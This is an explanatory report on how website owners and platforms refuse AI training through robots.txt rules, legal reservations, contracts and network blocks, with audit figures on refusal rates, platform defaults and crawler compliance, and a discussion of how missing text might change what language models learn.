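# Shrinking consent for AI training data and its effect on model behavior

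## Training data, permission and the question of who is left out

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on text that people wrote mostly for other purposes, much of it from the public web. Since 2023, a growing number of website owners have refused to let AI companies train on their pages, and many business customers insist on contracts that keep their records out of training. This raises the question of who should give permission, because the person who refuses is often not the person who wrote the text. A model trained only on the remaining text might also have different knowledge or behave differently. The most important losses would be reliable writing on health, law and the news, the perspectives of minorities, and professional norms such as confidentiality and candor about error.

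### How text enters a model

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the developer feeds it vast amounts of text, cut into tokens (units of about three quarters of an English word), and the model learns to predict the next one. Canadian privacy regulators who investigated OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describe pretraining this way in their report, hosted by British Columbia's privacy commissioner (OIPC). OpenAI's text came from publicly accessible websites and licensed third parties. To predict the next token well in a court judgment, a hospital discharge letter or a forum argument, a model has to pick up some of the facts, vocabulary and manners of such texts, which is why people care what the training data contains.

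In post-training, which follows pretraining, the developer shows the model examples of good answers, collects judgments on which of several answers is better, and adjusts the model toward the better ones. Anthropic (2026) says its model Claude Sonnet 5.5 was pretrained to acquire language capabilities, then post-trained to be an effective assistant that behaves in line with a document of values called Claude's constitution. Some of the people who supply material to developers are paid. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the company on the data-labeling services and paid contractors that contributed to Claude 4. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), an audit of the websites behind three large training datasets, notes that models trained only on web text do worse than models that also go through post-training.

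People's data can also enter training sets through records of their use of AI products. An Anthropic notice on model training lists conversations that users submit as feedback or have opted to share, and those that the company has flagged for violating its usage policy. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* likewise lists information from users and human trainers, along with public data, partners' data and synthetic data generated by AI models.

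European rules now require developers to publish a summary of their training content on a standard form, which makes it easier to see all the sources they use. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports more than ten trillion tokens of text. The sources include public datasets, among them Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages that many developers use to build their training data. They also include licensing deals, private datasets from other third parties, pages collected by the company's own crawler, user data, employees' use of internal versions, synthetic data and physical texts. The summary gives no share for any of them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the form requires different levels of detail for different sources to protect trade secrets. Outsiders can therefore learn which kinds of sources a developer used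 but not how much text came from each, and refusing to provide text through one source does not prevent developers from getting it through another.

### Four things that go by the name of consent

People who write about AI often use "consent" to mean different things. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026), a study of opt-outs on central European websites, distinguishes the legal reservation from the technical signal that carries it and the informed choice it supposedly expresses. The word can also refer to permission given by contract.

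The oldest kind of preference is technical. A public file on a website, called robots.txt, tells crawlers (programs that automatically visit and copy pages) which pages they may fetch. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) dates the idea to 1994, long before anyone trained chatbots. Under the current standard, the RFC Editor's *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules, which are "not a form of access authorization". A newer draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, would allow separate preferences on training, use as input to a model, and search. The working group has not yet agreed on this draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), which would still leave the recipient free to decide whether to follow a preference.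 The draft also warns that a line in robots.txt implies only that a server is its source, so the line could express the wish of an author, a publisher or a hosting company. Where nobody has stated a preference, the draft records it as "unknown".

A legal reservation has more force, at least in Europe. Article 4 of the EU copyright directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of text and data. The exception does not apply where the rightholders have "expressly reserved" that use "in an appropriate manner". Under Recital 18, a reservation for content that is public online must be machine-readable, through means such as metadata or a website's terms and conditions. For other content, a contract or a unilateral declaration can be enough. The EU's AI Act obliges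 developers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these reservations. Lawenda reports that, in October 2026, the EU's Court of Justice had yet to decide whether Article 4 covers the training of a language model at all.

Under this rule, silence counts as permission. Hutiri and colleagues object that this reverses copyright's usual requirement that a copier ask first, and they call the result "opt-in by default". Longpre and colleagues take no position on whether the absence of a restriction implies consent. The power to reserve rights also belongs to the rightholder, who may not be the author and may not control the website. A single song can have several singers, a songwriter, a producer and sound engineers. Any of them may hold rights in it, and they may all lack access to the robots.txt file of the site that streams it.

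Contracts bind only their parties. Three kinds matter for training data. A website's terms of service bind its visitors, a licensing deal lets an AI company use content for a price, and a no-training term in a business contract keeps the customer's data out of training. Terms of service are written in plain language, so they can draw distinctions that robots.txt cannot, such as banning only commercial use. Longpre and colleagues found that a site's terms and its robots.txt often contradict each other, and that most crawlers do not follow the terms. Under the draft by Keller and Thomson, an agreement that expressly permits a use would probably prevail over a machine-readable refusal, so a publisher could refuse every crawler and still license the same archive to one company.

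None of this requires that the writer knew or agreed. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) takes its standard from medical ethics, where consent is valid only if the person is informed, acts voluntarily and is capable of deciding. Under the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, consent requires "a clear affirmative act" that is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people can withdraw it. Pistilli and Trevelin doubt that anyone can meet this standard for generative AI. A voice actor who agrees to narrate audiobooks cannot foresee a synthetic voice that endorses politicians, and once a model has learned from the recordings, no one can easily remove them. This standard may be too strict for ordinary writing, since nobody who publishes an essay foresees all its readers. Still, a line in robots.txt falls far short of the consent that medical ethics requires.

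A signed contract does not guarantee meaningful consent. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) describes Fiona, a commercial content moderator whose work contract allowed a company to use her data. She felt informed when she agreed, but in certain contexts she could not later withdraw. Sabrina, a volunteer moderator, knew about the training and objected to it, and did not want her continued work to be treated as consent.

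### One message in a company's chat archive

Suppose an engineer at a water company tells a colleague in the firm's internal chat that she passed a pump she should have failed. She says she has told her supervisor and would like someone else to recheck her last ten inspections. People seldom post small examples of professional conduct like this on a website. May an AI company train on her message?

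The robots.txt file doesn't help here because the archive sits behind a login, and a crawler that respects passwords, as Anthropic describes its own, will never reach the message. Article 4 helps little more, since it covers only works to which the copier has lawful access, and an outsider has none. If the firm hands the archive over, access may become lawful, but the right to opt out of mining then belongs to the copyright owner, which in many countries is the employer. A message this short may not be protected by copyright at all, and copyright law requires no authorization to mine mere facts, as Recital 9 of the directive confirms.

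Whether an engineer's workplace chat messages become training data depends in practice on contracts to which the engineer is not a party. The firm's agreement with its chat software supplier, or with an AI company whose assistant searches the chat archive, may prohibit training on the messages. The firm might also sell the archive for training. Anthropic lists "non-public datasets obtained from businesses" among its sources, but its published summary for Claude Opus 5 says only that private third-party data covers "diverse domains and content types", so outsiders can't tell whether it includes workplace chat.

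No one has asked the employee whether a machine may learn from her mistake. She might be mortified by the idea, or she might be glad that it learned how to admit one. If her employer asked, she probably could not answer freely, because it pays her wages. The GDPR does not always require her consent, which is only one of several legal grounds for processing personal data.

The permissions on the message change again when she moves it, even though her wishes may not have changed. If she pastes it into a chatbot from a private account and clicks the thumbs-up button, it can become user feedback that the developer may train on. If she posts it in a public forum, it falls under the forum's robots.txt file, which she does not write.

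Lawenda uses the term "delegated consent" for a signal that a platform sets on behalf of its users. An employer's no-training term is similar, because one party's decision covers thousands of people's words. So neither a refusal nor the absence of one is good evidence of what writers want. But withheld text is missing from the training data whether its author or a company lawyer withheld it. The effect on the model depends on whether the people who decide withhold some kinds of writing more than others.

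### Less data and different data

Refusals can shrink a body of training data and change its mix. Suppose a collection has 1,000 documents, 100 of them by nurses writing about their work, and refusals remove 100 documents. If the removed documents are a random sample, about 90 of the remaining 900 will be by nurses, and their share will still be about 10 percent. If nurses wrote half of the removed documents, their share will fall to about 5.6 percent. If only the hospitals refuse, and this removes all 100 of the nurses' documents, their share will fall to zero.

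When some sources are more likely than others to refuse permission, the remaining data differs from the whole. Researchers call this a selection effect. Its size depends on how strongly refusal is correlated with the trait in question, so the total number of refusals can be a bad guide to it. A small loss concentrated in a single profession may remove most of what that profession wrote, while a large loss spread evenly across sources may have little effect.

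The mix of training data can matter even where the volume does not, because much of the web is repetitive. Ten trillion tokens of text will include the boiling point of water many times, so a model would still learn it if a tenth of those pages vanished at random. A way of reasoning that only a few sources practice could disappear from the data if those sources were removed. The developer can make up the lost volume by crawling more widely, but adding more common material will not restore what those sources provided.

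This is only a tendency. Random losses can hurt a language that has few pages, and selective losses can be harmless if the substance survives elsewhere, as when an encyclopedia summarizes the reporting of a newspaper that has blocked every crawler. Longpre and colleagues expected that refusals, if developers respect them or courts enforce them, would both reduce the data and shift it away from news and forums toward older material. Lawenda adds a technical reason to expect selective losses. Sites that refuse Common Crawl's crawler are missing from every dataset built on that crawl, so one refusal can affect many models. The selection need not reflect anyone's opinions about AI, since a few platforms' default settings may change how much Czech, Slovak or Hungarian text remains available for training, though Lawenda's data do not measure that effect.

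### From refusal to behavior

For refusals to change how a chatbot behaves, the refused material must be missing from the training data, its absence must change the data's composition, and that change must alter what the model learns in a way that affects its behavior.

Text may end up in training data even if its publisher refuses crawlers. Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, and Anthropic commits to respecting it "where appropriate", which leaves the company some discretion. The text may already be in an older crawl, another site may have copied it, or the publisher may have signed a licensing deal. Missing documents don't change the composition of the data if they resemble the ones that remain, or if the developer gives extra weight to similar material that remains.

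A model may learn much the same things even if the composition of its training data changes. As Hutiri and colleagues point out, a model that has learned from the original data can produce synthetic data for training its successors, and nobody can then trace the original owners. A site whose owner refuses permission today may therefore still influence models through text that contains none of its sentences. Finally, a model can learn something different and still behave as before, because post-training shapes its behavior directly and retrieval, which means fetching a page when a user asks a question, can supply facts missing from the training data.

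Even a large count of robots.txt files measures only how often websites refuse crawlers, not how losing their text affects what models learn. Comparing the test scores of two models that differ only in whether their training data included the refused text can help show the effect on learning. But a gap in scores would still not show that an assistant, after post-training, treats a patient or a client any differently.

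Text can also be missing from training data for reasons other than refused consent. Developers remove duplicates and material they judge illegal, and most of what people write at work never reaches the public web. The engineer's message was not in any crawl before her employer signed a no-training term, so the term prevented an addition to the training data but removed nothing from it. Testing whether this makes models worse would require comparing them with models trained on workplace archives.

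## How websites refuse AI training, and which ones do

A website owner who wants to keep pages out of AI training usually starts with robots.txt. A file that refuses several companies might look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
Disallow: /checkout/
```

Each group names a crawler and then lists the paths it should not visit. A lone slash means the whole site. GPTBot collects text for OpenAI, and CCBot collects pages for the Common Crawl archive. Sites use the name Google-Extended to keep their pages out of training for Google's Gemini models. The asterisk covers every crawler the file does not name, so an ordinary search engine may visit everything except the checkout pages.

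### The forms of refusal

Lawenda crawled websites in five countries in October 2026 and found that in Poland, Hungary and Germany, the most common way to refuse AI training is a rule that names specific crawlers. Such a rule bans those crawlers from visiting, whatever the purpose of the visit. The site's owner has to know what each company calls its crawler and add new names as they appear. Of the sites that refuse this way, between 20 percent (Poland) and 42 percent (Slovakia) name only one operator's crawlers. Only 18 percent in Hungary and 53 percent in Poland also ban CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler.

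The Content-Signal line in the last group covers how a page may be used after a crawler has fetched it. Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages on behalf of many sites, introduced these signals in 2025. With the values above, the owner allows search engines to index the site but refuses AI training. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has a competing notation for a similar purpose. In the example in *AI Preference Attachment* (2025), the line reads "Content-Usage: train-ai=n", and a server can also send it with each page. Having to choose between notations is awkward for owners because software built for older robots.txt files may skip a line it cannot parse. According to Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, Google's software skips such lines.

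The TDM Reservation Protocol, or TDMRep, fits European copyright law more closely than any other form of opt-out. It lets a site reserve its text and data mining rights under Article 4 through a file on the site, a header or a tag in the page. Hardly any sites use it; Lawenda found TDMRep files with an opt-out on between 1 and 173 domains per country.

Websites can refuse AI training in the text of their terms of service, but ordinary sites seldom do. Lawenda randomly sampled 8,000 sites per country that link to a terms page and estimated that such refusals would cover between 0.005 percent (Slovakia) and 0.092 percent (Poland) of all reachable sites. Even in Germany, where two thirds of sites link to a terms page, counting refusals that appear only in the terms would raise the total number of opt-outs by about 5 percent.

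A site can also block crawlers at the network level. Its own server, or a company such as Cloudflare that handles its traffic, recognizes the crawler and does not deliver the page. Unlike the other forms of refusal, which are requests, a block does not depend on the cooperation of the crawler's operator, but it works only on crawlers that the server can recognize. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked the owners of new domains whether they want to block AI crawlers. Network blocks do not appear in any public file, so counts based on robots.txt, including all those below, miss the sites that rely on blocking alone.

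### One line for several companies

On October 30, 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each announced that they would honor a single robots.txt entry as a refusal of AI training. The same day Kevin Kelley, the Anthropic engineer who wrote the specification, told an IETF mailing list that Anthropic had started to build support for it. The example in Kelley's draft, which Rijo (2026) reproduces in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, has three lines:

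```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The entry has a purpose where a robots.txt file normally has a crawler's name, and the paths below it mark which pages the owner wants kept out of training. Here the owner refuses training on the whole site except the press kit. This method needs no new file format. Kelley writes in the abstract of *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* that the draft "introduces no new directive names and no new grammar", so existing crawlers could read the entry with little change.

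Existing refusals do not carry over under the draft. Sasson points out that a group addressed to all crawlers can never match the new name, and that a file without the new group states no preference. No robots.txt file had the new group when Kelley submitted the draft. The group also doesn't stop crawling, since a training crawler that respects it will still request the page. An owner who wants to save bandwidth, or who doesn't trust the company to keep the downloaded pages out of training, still needs the old rules or a block.

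The four companies have different timetables. Microsoft will honor the line from February 1, 2027, and Google aims for early 2027. *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, from OpenAI, calls the effort voluntary, promises support "in the coming months" and says OpenAI's existing crawler controls will continue to apply. Abu-Fadel's (2026) *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* reports that Anthropic was rolling out support by November 10. Meta has not committed to the line, although a spokesperson said the company supports publishers' ability to express preferences.

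The line is not an internet standard. Cooper (2026) explains in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that anyone may submit a draft to the IETF, and that people submit more than a thousand a year. The working group on AI preferences had adopted two other drafts, one defining the categories of use and one attaching them to websites, but had not yet considered Kelley's. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition that works on standards for publishers, called the companies' joint backing of an unreviewed draft "the antithesis" of the standards process. The complaint is fair on procedure, but formal status may matter less to a publisher than who reads the file. Cooper expects that adoption by the four largest search and AI providers could make the line a standard in practice, whatever the IETF decides.

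A more serious problem is that the line covers only training, not search or retrieval. Cooper finds the omission of search odd, since the two companies that represent almost the entire web search market have signed up and could have made "search yes, training no" easy to declare. The companies also differ on how far a refusal extends. Google will treat the line as if the site had disallowed Google-Extended, which covers both training and grounding, Google's word for supplying pages to Gemini as it answers. *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Microsoft as saying it will let owners choose "training, grounding, or both", and sites will stay eligible for ordinary Bing results whichever they choose. OpenAI had not explained which rule it would follow if the shared line conflicted with a rule for GPTBot.

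Abu-Fadel reports that Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that works with online publishers, called the line "window dressing" because, he said, the companies have not promised to stop buying text from third-party scrapers or taking it from Common Crawl. In principle, a preference about use could apply to a text wherever a developer obtained it, but nobody has committed to making it do so.

Some existing refusals will lapse. Microsoft now treats two older page tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as limits on AI use, but it will stop doing so on March 1, 2027. After that, it will treat owners who used those tags and missed the announcements as if they had never refused. Sasson adds that once Microsoft detects one of the new preferences anywhere on a site, it disregards the old tags on all the site's other pages, so owners who convert gradually can lose the old tags' limits on pages they haven't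 converted yet.

### The audit of 2024

Any estimate of how much text these refusals cover starts with the audit by Longpre and colleagues, which spans the period when refusing AI became common. They began with three public training corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, all built from Common Crawl. From each they took the 2,000 domains that supplied the most tokens, which made 3,950 after they merged the overlapping lists. To represent the many domains that supply less text, they also drew 10,000 at random from the ten million that appear in all three corpora. They then used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to recover each site's robots.txt and terms of service month by month from January 2016 to April 2024. Human annotators labeled the purpose of each of the 3,950 top sites and of 2,000 sites from the random sample.

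Sites that completely barred at least one AI organization's crawler accounted for about 1 percent of the tokens in the three corpora in mid-2023 and 5 to 7 percent by April 2024. In the head, the share rose over the same period from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent, depending on the corpus. The increase directly followed the introduction of OpenAI's GPTBot and Google's Google-Extended, which gave site owners names to list in robots.txt. Most of the sites that added complete bans had already restricted some directories or search pages, so these were mainly owners who had maintained their robots.txt files for years.

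News sites led the rise in full bans, and forums and social media sites contributed to it. In the head, which consists of the largest sites in the training data, nearly 45 percent of news tokens came from sites with a full ban by April 2024, up from 3 percent a year earlier. The tail of smaller sites contains more shops, blogs and organizations' sites. Longpre and colleagues note that a crawl that obeyed every ban would therefore have drawn a larger share of its text from shops and organizations. Reputable news sites refuse several times as often as those that spread misinformation.

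In the headline numbers, a site counted as restricted if it barred any one of seven organizations, including the Internet Archive, which trains no chatbots. No single developer lost access to all of the restricted text. In the head of C4, sites that barred OpenAI held 25.9 percent of the tokens. The figure was 13.3 percent for Anthropic and for Common Crawl, 9.8 percent for Google's AI control, and 4.1 percent for Meta. Site owners seem to have refused the companies they had heard of. A lesser-known developer that obeyed every rule addressed to it could still have collected most of what OpenAI could not. The percentages also describe text that was already in the corpora (C4 dates from April 2019), so they measure what a developer would lose by crawling again and obeying the restrictions. Copies collected earlier were not affected.

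Terms of service were far more restrictive than robots.txt. Between 45 and 55 percent of the tokens in the three corpora came from sites whose terms restrict the use of their data in some way, while 5 to 7 percent came from sites whose robots.txt fully blocks at least one AI organization. At least 38 percent of the tokens therefore came from sites that impose some restriction in their terms but do not fully block any AI organization in robots.txt. Part of this gap is real contradiction, and part arises because terms can draw finer distinctions than robots.txt can. Which document a developer treats as the owner's wish therefore changes the share of tokens counted as restricted more than a year of new refusals did.

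Longpre and colleagues also projected that full bans would reach another 2 to 4 percent of all tokens, and another 7 to 11 percent of those in the head, by April 2025.

### Why later counts look so different

Counts from the following two years do not test that forecast, because they count sites, not tokens. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), whose result Lawenda cites, found that 10.6 percent of the million most popular sites in Chrome browser data fully blocked GPTBot. The economist Meng Liu (2026), in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, classified 202,335 sites that rank among the first ten Google results for a large set of searches. In August 2026, 21,889 of them, or 10.8 percent, blocked at least one of seventeen AI crawlers. The two figures cannot show a trend, because they cover different sets of sites and the first counts blocks of a single crawler while the second counts blocks of any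 of seventeen.

Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed a broader set of sites. According to Lawenda, they fetched robots.txt and two newer files, ai.txt and llms.txt, from the 4.08 million hosts on Tranco, a public ranking of sites by popularity. The list includes many lesser-known sites, but all of them have enough visitors to be ranked, unlike most of the sites in Lawenda's own study.

| Who counted | What they counted | Date | Share refusing |
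|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Tokens in three corpora | April 2024 | 5–7% |
| Longpre and colleagues | Tokens from the largest sources | April 2024 | 20–33% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | The million most popular sites, GPTBot only | Published 2025 | 10.6% |
| Liu | Sites in Google's first ten results | August 2026 | 10.8% |
| Lawenda | Sites in five countries that Common Crawl had recorded | October 2026 | 0.70–3.82% |
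| Lawenda | Randomly drawn Slovak domains | October 2026 | 4.30% |

All of these figures can be right at once. In a corpus of 1,000 sites, for example, ten large sites might supply half the text in equal parts and 990 small ones the rest. If three of the large sites and ten of the small ones refuse, the refusal rate is 1.3 percent by site but about 15.5 percent by token, nearly all of it from the three large sites. A study of only the ten largest sites would report 30 percent.

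On the real web, restrictions are more common among the sites that supply the most text. In Lawenda's summary of Longpre's data, 26.5 percent of the top domains by token count have restrictive rules, compared with 3.4 percent of the random sample. Popularity is a third measure, since a busy shop or video site may draw millions of visitors and supply little text, while a rarely visited archive of court judgments may supply a great deal. Counts by token are the most useful for estimating what a training corpus loses, while counts by site are better for learning how many owners have refused or had someone refuse for them.

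### Who refuses on behalf of small websites

Lawenda investigated who had written the refusals. The study crawled every domain that Common Crawl had recorded between July and September 2026 for Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany, plus more Polish domains found in older crawls and through links. Of these, 3,445,751 responded. A site counted as opting out if it barred a named AI crawler from the whole site or carried a TDMRep reservation, a signal against training or a "noai" tag. It also counted if it refused in plain words in robots.txt comments or one of the two newer files. A rule that blocked all crawlers did not count, because it does not specify an AI use.

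By this definition, 45,837 sites (1.33 percent) opt out. The rate runs from 0.70 percent in Germany to 3.82 percent in the Czech Republic, with Slovakia at 2.94 percent and Poland at 2.08 percent. Including sites that block every crawler shifts the range only to 1.19–4.03 percent. In a blind check of 300 sites, a language model's labels matched the classification on 299.

To find the source of each refusal, Lawenda compared the files with the templates that platforms and hosting companies write for their customers, and looked for files that were identical byte for byte. Default settings produced 78 percent of the Czech opt-outs and 71 percent of the Slovak ones, compared with 15 to 20 percent in the other three countries. Almost all of these Czech and Slovak cases trace back to one company, Shoptet, which runs software for online shops. The default line in its files allows search, leaves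 AI answers open and refuses training, and about 60 percent of its Czech shops carry exactly that line. Archived copies show that 23 of 25 sampled shops gained the line between mid-August and mid-September 2026.

Without the Shoptet template, the Czech rate would fall from 3.82 to 0.84 percent, assuming that its shops would not have refused in some other way. A single software release seems to have more than quadrupled, in about a month, the number of Czech sites that refuse AI training, quite possibly without most of the shopkeepers noticing. Most Czech sites that opt out are web shops, so a developer that honored every refusal would mainly lose product descriptions and delivery terms. The national rate is therefore a poor guide to whether Czech models would lose text about medicine or law.

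Most website owners keep their platform's default setting for AI crawlers. The Polish shop platform IdoSell blocks these crawlers by default, and 95.2 percent of its shops have the block. Squarespace, a website builder, leaves the choice to its customers, and 0.19 percent of its live sites in the study have turned the block on. Between 0.32 and 2.09 percent of the sites that Cloudflare serves use the refusal file it offers. In Lawenda's statistical model, platforms account for 90 percent of the difference between the Czech and German rates and 84 percent of the difference between the Slovak and German rates. This association doesn't prove that platforms cause the differences, but it leaves little for national law or attitudes to explain.

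In Poland, Hungary and Germany, files that match no template are the most frequent source of refusals. Many of these do not appear to be the considered decisions envisioned in the law, since 43 percent bore signs that software had generated them. After Lawenda removed trivial differences between files, the share of sites with an individually written refusal fell to between 0.23 and 0.44 percent.

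Starting from Common Crawl's list introduced an error, which Lawenda measured for one country, Slovakia. The Slovak registry publishes all 493,505 of its registered domains, and the study drew 10,000 at random, of which 7,787 responded. In this sample 4.30 percent opt out, compared with 2.94 percent of Slovak sites on the Common Crawl list, so the list misses about a third of the refusals. The gap comes from sites that bar CCBot, which make up 2.75 percent of sites off the list and 0.35 percent of sites on it. Sites that opt out without barring CCBot are about equally common in both groups.

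The fuller sample also weakens the finding about defaults. Vendor defaults account for 30 percent of opt-outs among the randomly drawn Slovak domains, compared with 71 percent on the list. The Shoptet line names no crawler, so its shops remain in Common Crawl and on the list, whereas the file Cloudflare offers blocks CCBot, which removes its users from the list. The 78 percent for the Czech Republic is therefore probably too high as well, though no Czech registry list is available to check it. The older audit by Longpre and colleagues is less affected. Common Crawl collected nearly all the text in their three corpora before the middle of 2023, so the sample still includes sites that blocked crawlers later, though it lacks sites created since then.

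Sites on the Tranco popularity ranking opt out 3.6 to 13.0 times as often as unranked sites in the same country, and 31.3 percent of the 131 German sites in the world's top 10,000 opt out. The gap remains after adjustment for platform and country. Lawenda doubts that money and staff alone explain it. Owners of popular sites may have text that AI companies value more, or they may have read more about the dispute. Owners of prominent sites are the most likely to refuse deliberately, while the small sites that refuse mostly do so when a platform changes a setting for many sites at once.

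### What refusing takes, and what it costs

Very low rates of voluntary refusal might mean that most people don't mind, or that they don't know how to refuse or cannot. *Somesite I used to crawl* (2025), by Enze Liu and colleagues at UC San Diego and elsewhere, examined this question by surveying artists, who have obvious reasons to care about AI training. It also measured popular websites. Lawenda cites it for the finding that platform features such as the Squarespace switch matter for creators.

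An illustrator with an online portfolio may fail to keep her work out of AI training for lack of awareness, agency or efficacy, the three terms in the study's subtitle. She may never have heard of robots.txt. If she has, the company that hosts her portfolio may write the file and not let her edit it, so she can refuse only through the host's settings page. Even if she finds the right setting, it works only if crawlers obey it. Someone who runs her own server has fewer obstacles, but she needs to know the names of a dozen crawlers. These obstacles make the low use of the Squarespace switch hard to interpret. Lawenda did not ask owners whether they knew of the switch, and suggests surveying them next.

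Ease matters to site owners who refuse AI training. Of the 14,638 sites in Liu's sample that block Google-Extended, nearly two thirds use Cloudflare's ready-made file, which owners can add with one click. Owners of the other 5,400, which include nearly all the large sites, wrote the rule themselves.

Websites lose almost no visitors when they refuse to supply training text. Blocking Google-Extended does not affect a site's place in Google Search. According to a 2026 study by Yu-Kai Lin that Liu cites, news sites lose traffic rank when they block OpenAI's search crawler, but not when they block its training crawler. In the summer of 2026, a change to Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear above search results with links to their sources, showed what happens when sites do lose visitors by refusing.

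Until then, a site could stay out of AI Overviews only by damaging its listing in ordinary search. Publishers complained that this left them no real choice, and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to offer one. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* announced a switch that removes a site from AI answers without lowering its position in other search results. Google opened it to all websites on August 31. The switch does not affect training, and Google's help page directs owners to Google-Extended if they want to limit that.

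Liu examined whether sites used the opt-out setting, particularly the roughly 22,000 that already blocked AI crawlers. Outsiders can't see the setting, so Liu looked for sites that kept their rank in the ordinary results but disappeared from the sources of the AI answer. The data were archived results pages for 129,057 searches, with two pages from before the change and one from after it for each search. Liu could test the method on the search consultancy Zyppy, which had publicly described opting out. Zyppy appeared as a source on 6 of 10 relevant pages shortly before the change and on none of 7 while it was opted out.

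Few other sites left. A week after the switch became available, more than 99.5 percent of 14,871 sites that block AI crawlers still appeared as sources, and by mid-November there was still no sign of a large departure. Among sites that block Google-Extended and ranked on only one results page, AI Overviews did not cite 62 to 64 percent before the change and 62 percent afterward. When Liu followed the same sites on the same searches and limited the weight of very large sites, the blockers' citation rate rose by 1.1 percentage points relative to sites that block nothing, from a base of about 43 percent. Without that limit, the relative rate fell by 2.6 points, but Amazon, PubMed Central and Reddit account for the fall, and all three still appeared as sources in November.

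Owners who had refused to let Google train its models on their content thus stayed in Google's answers even though they could leave. Liu suggests several reasons. A cited site gets some clicks, and a site that leaves gives up its place to a competitor while Google still produces an answer. Some owners may be waiting to see what others do, and Google reportedly pays about a hundred invited publishers when their content contributes. Eleven weeks is also a short time to learn about a new setting and decide to use it. Still, these owners had a record of refusing AI, and the most obvious difference between refusing training and leaving the answers is that leaving loses visitors.

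The same trade-off may affect how many people use the shared training opt-out line. Google also applies the line to grounding, so a site that adds it loses visibility in the Gemini app's answers, as Sasson points out. AI Overviews are exempt because they have their own switch. If owners treat the Gemini app as they have treated AI Overviews, some who would prefer to keep their text out of training will not add the line, and a count of robots.txt files will include them among owners with no objection.

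## What a refusal removes from training data

Suppose a local newspaper published an article about a contaminated well in 2021, then changed its robots.txt file in 2024 to disallow GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot. The article disappears from the training data of later models only if those crawlers obey the file, developers stop using copies from before 2024, and developers don't get a copy from another source.

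### Whether crawlers obey

The best-known training crawlers obey robots.txt. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) tracked 130 self-identified bots on 36 websites over 40 days while changing the sites' robots.txt files in stages. When the files banned all bots from the whole site, GPTBot and ClaudeBot both scored 1.0 for compliance on a scale from 0 to 1. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's Chinese parent company ByteDance, scored 0.028. As a group, the bots that collect data for AI scored 0.771, and AI search crawlers scored 0.348.

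Enze Liu and colleagues got similar results in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*. Seven crawlers that visited their test sites obeyed robots.txt, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot, CCBot and the crawlers of Amazon, Apple and Meta. Bytespider downloaded the file but ignored it. Compliance was much worse among 23 third-party crawlers, 20 of which never requested the file.

The newspaper's rules probably work against the three crawlers they name. They do not cover Bytespider, which would probably have ignored them anyway. Kim and colleagues could score only the bots that identified themselves, so their averages may overstate how well crawlers in general comply.

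A site owner who doesn't want to rely on crawlers obeying a request to stay out can have the server block them. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) tested how websites respond to eight AI crawlers and fetchers (programs that retrieve a page when a chatbot's user asks for something). It found that 1,522 sites, 32 percent of those tested, denied at least one of the eight. Of these, 726 denied all eight and 350 denied only the training crawlers.

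A site's robots.txt file often doesn't match what its server does. Among sites whose file disallows a fetcher, 62 percent served it the page anyway, and in 88 percent of denials, the site's file did not disallow the fetcher. Both figures are for fetchers, not training crawlers.

### Copies from before the refusal

CCBot obeys the newspaper's refusal, so the well article stays out of Common Crawl's new archives. The refusal has no effect on the archives from 2021 to 2024, because a developer who downloads one never contacts the newspaper's website.

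*How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong et al., 2025) studies this problem in CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion image links with captions, extracted from Common Crawl. Developers use CommonPool to train models that connect pictures with words, and it had more than two million downloads by July 2025. The study took a small edition of the collection, kept only the English captions, and examined the 50 domains that supply the most images. These domains account for about 45 percent of that edition.

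Lee and colleagues could read the current robots.txt rules for 1,126,876 of the images in the collection. Of those, 313,920 (28 percent) came from sites that now completely bar Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, even though every link in the collection came from Common Crawl. Since CCBot obeys robots.txt, they suggest that the owners refused after Common Crawl had archived their pages. That is probably right for many of them, but some image hosts might have barred CCBot all along. Common Crawl records an image's address when it visits a page that displays the image, and that page may belong to a different site.

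CommonPool still links to images on sites whose owners have refused CCBot, the crawler that found them. Anyone who downloads the dataset fetches the images directly from the sites that host them, and by default the download software does not identify itself as CCBot or GPTBot, so rules against those names don't cover it. A ban on all crawlers a site doesn't name would cover it, but only 18,595 of the images came from sites with such a ban.

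CommonPool contains only links to images, so deleting an image works better than refusing a crawler. In the smallest edition, about 23 percent of the links did not lead to a downloadable image when Lee and colleagues tried them. Text collections such as C4 store the text itself, so deleting a page has no effect on existing copies of the collection. Developers can apply current refusals to older archives, as the makers of the open Swiss model Apertus did, but robots.txt does not require them to.

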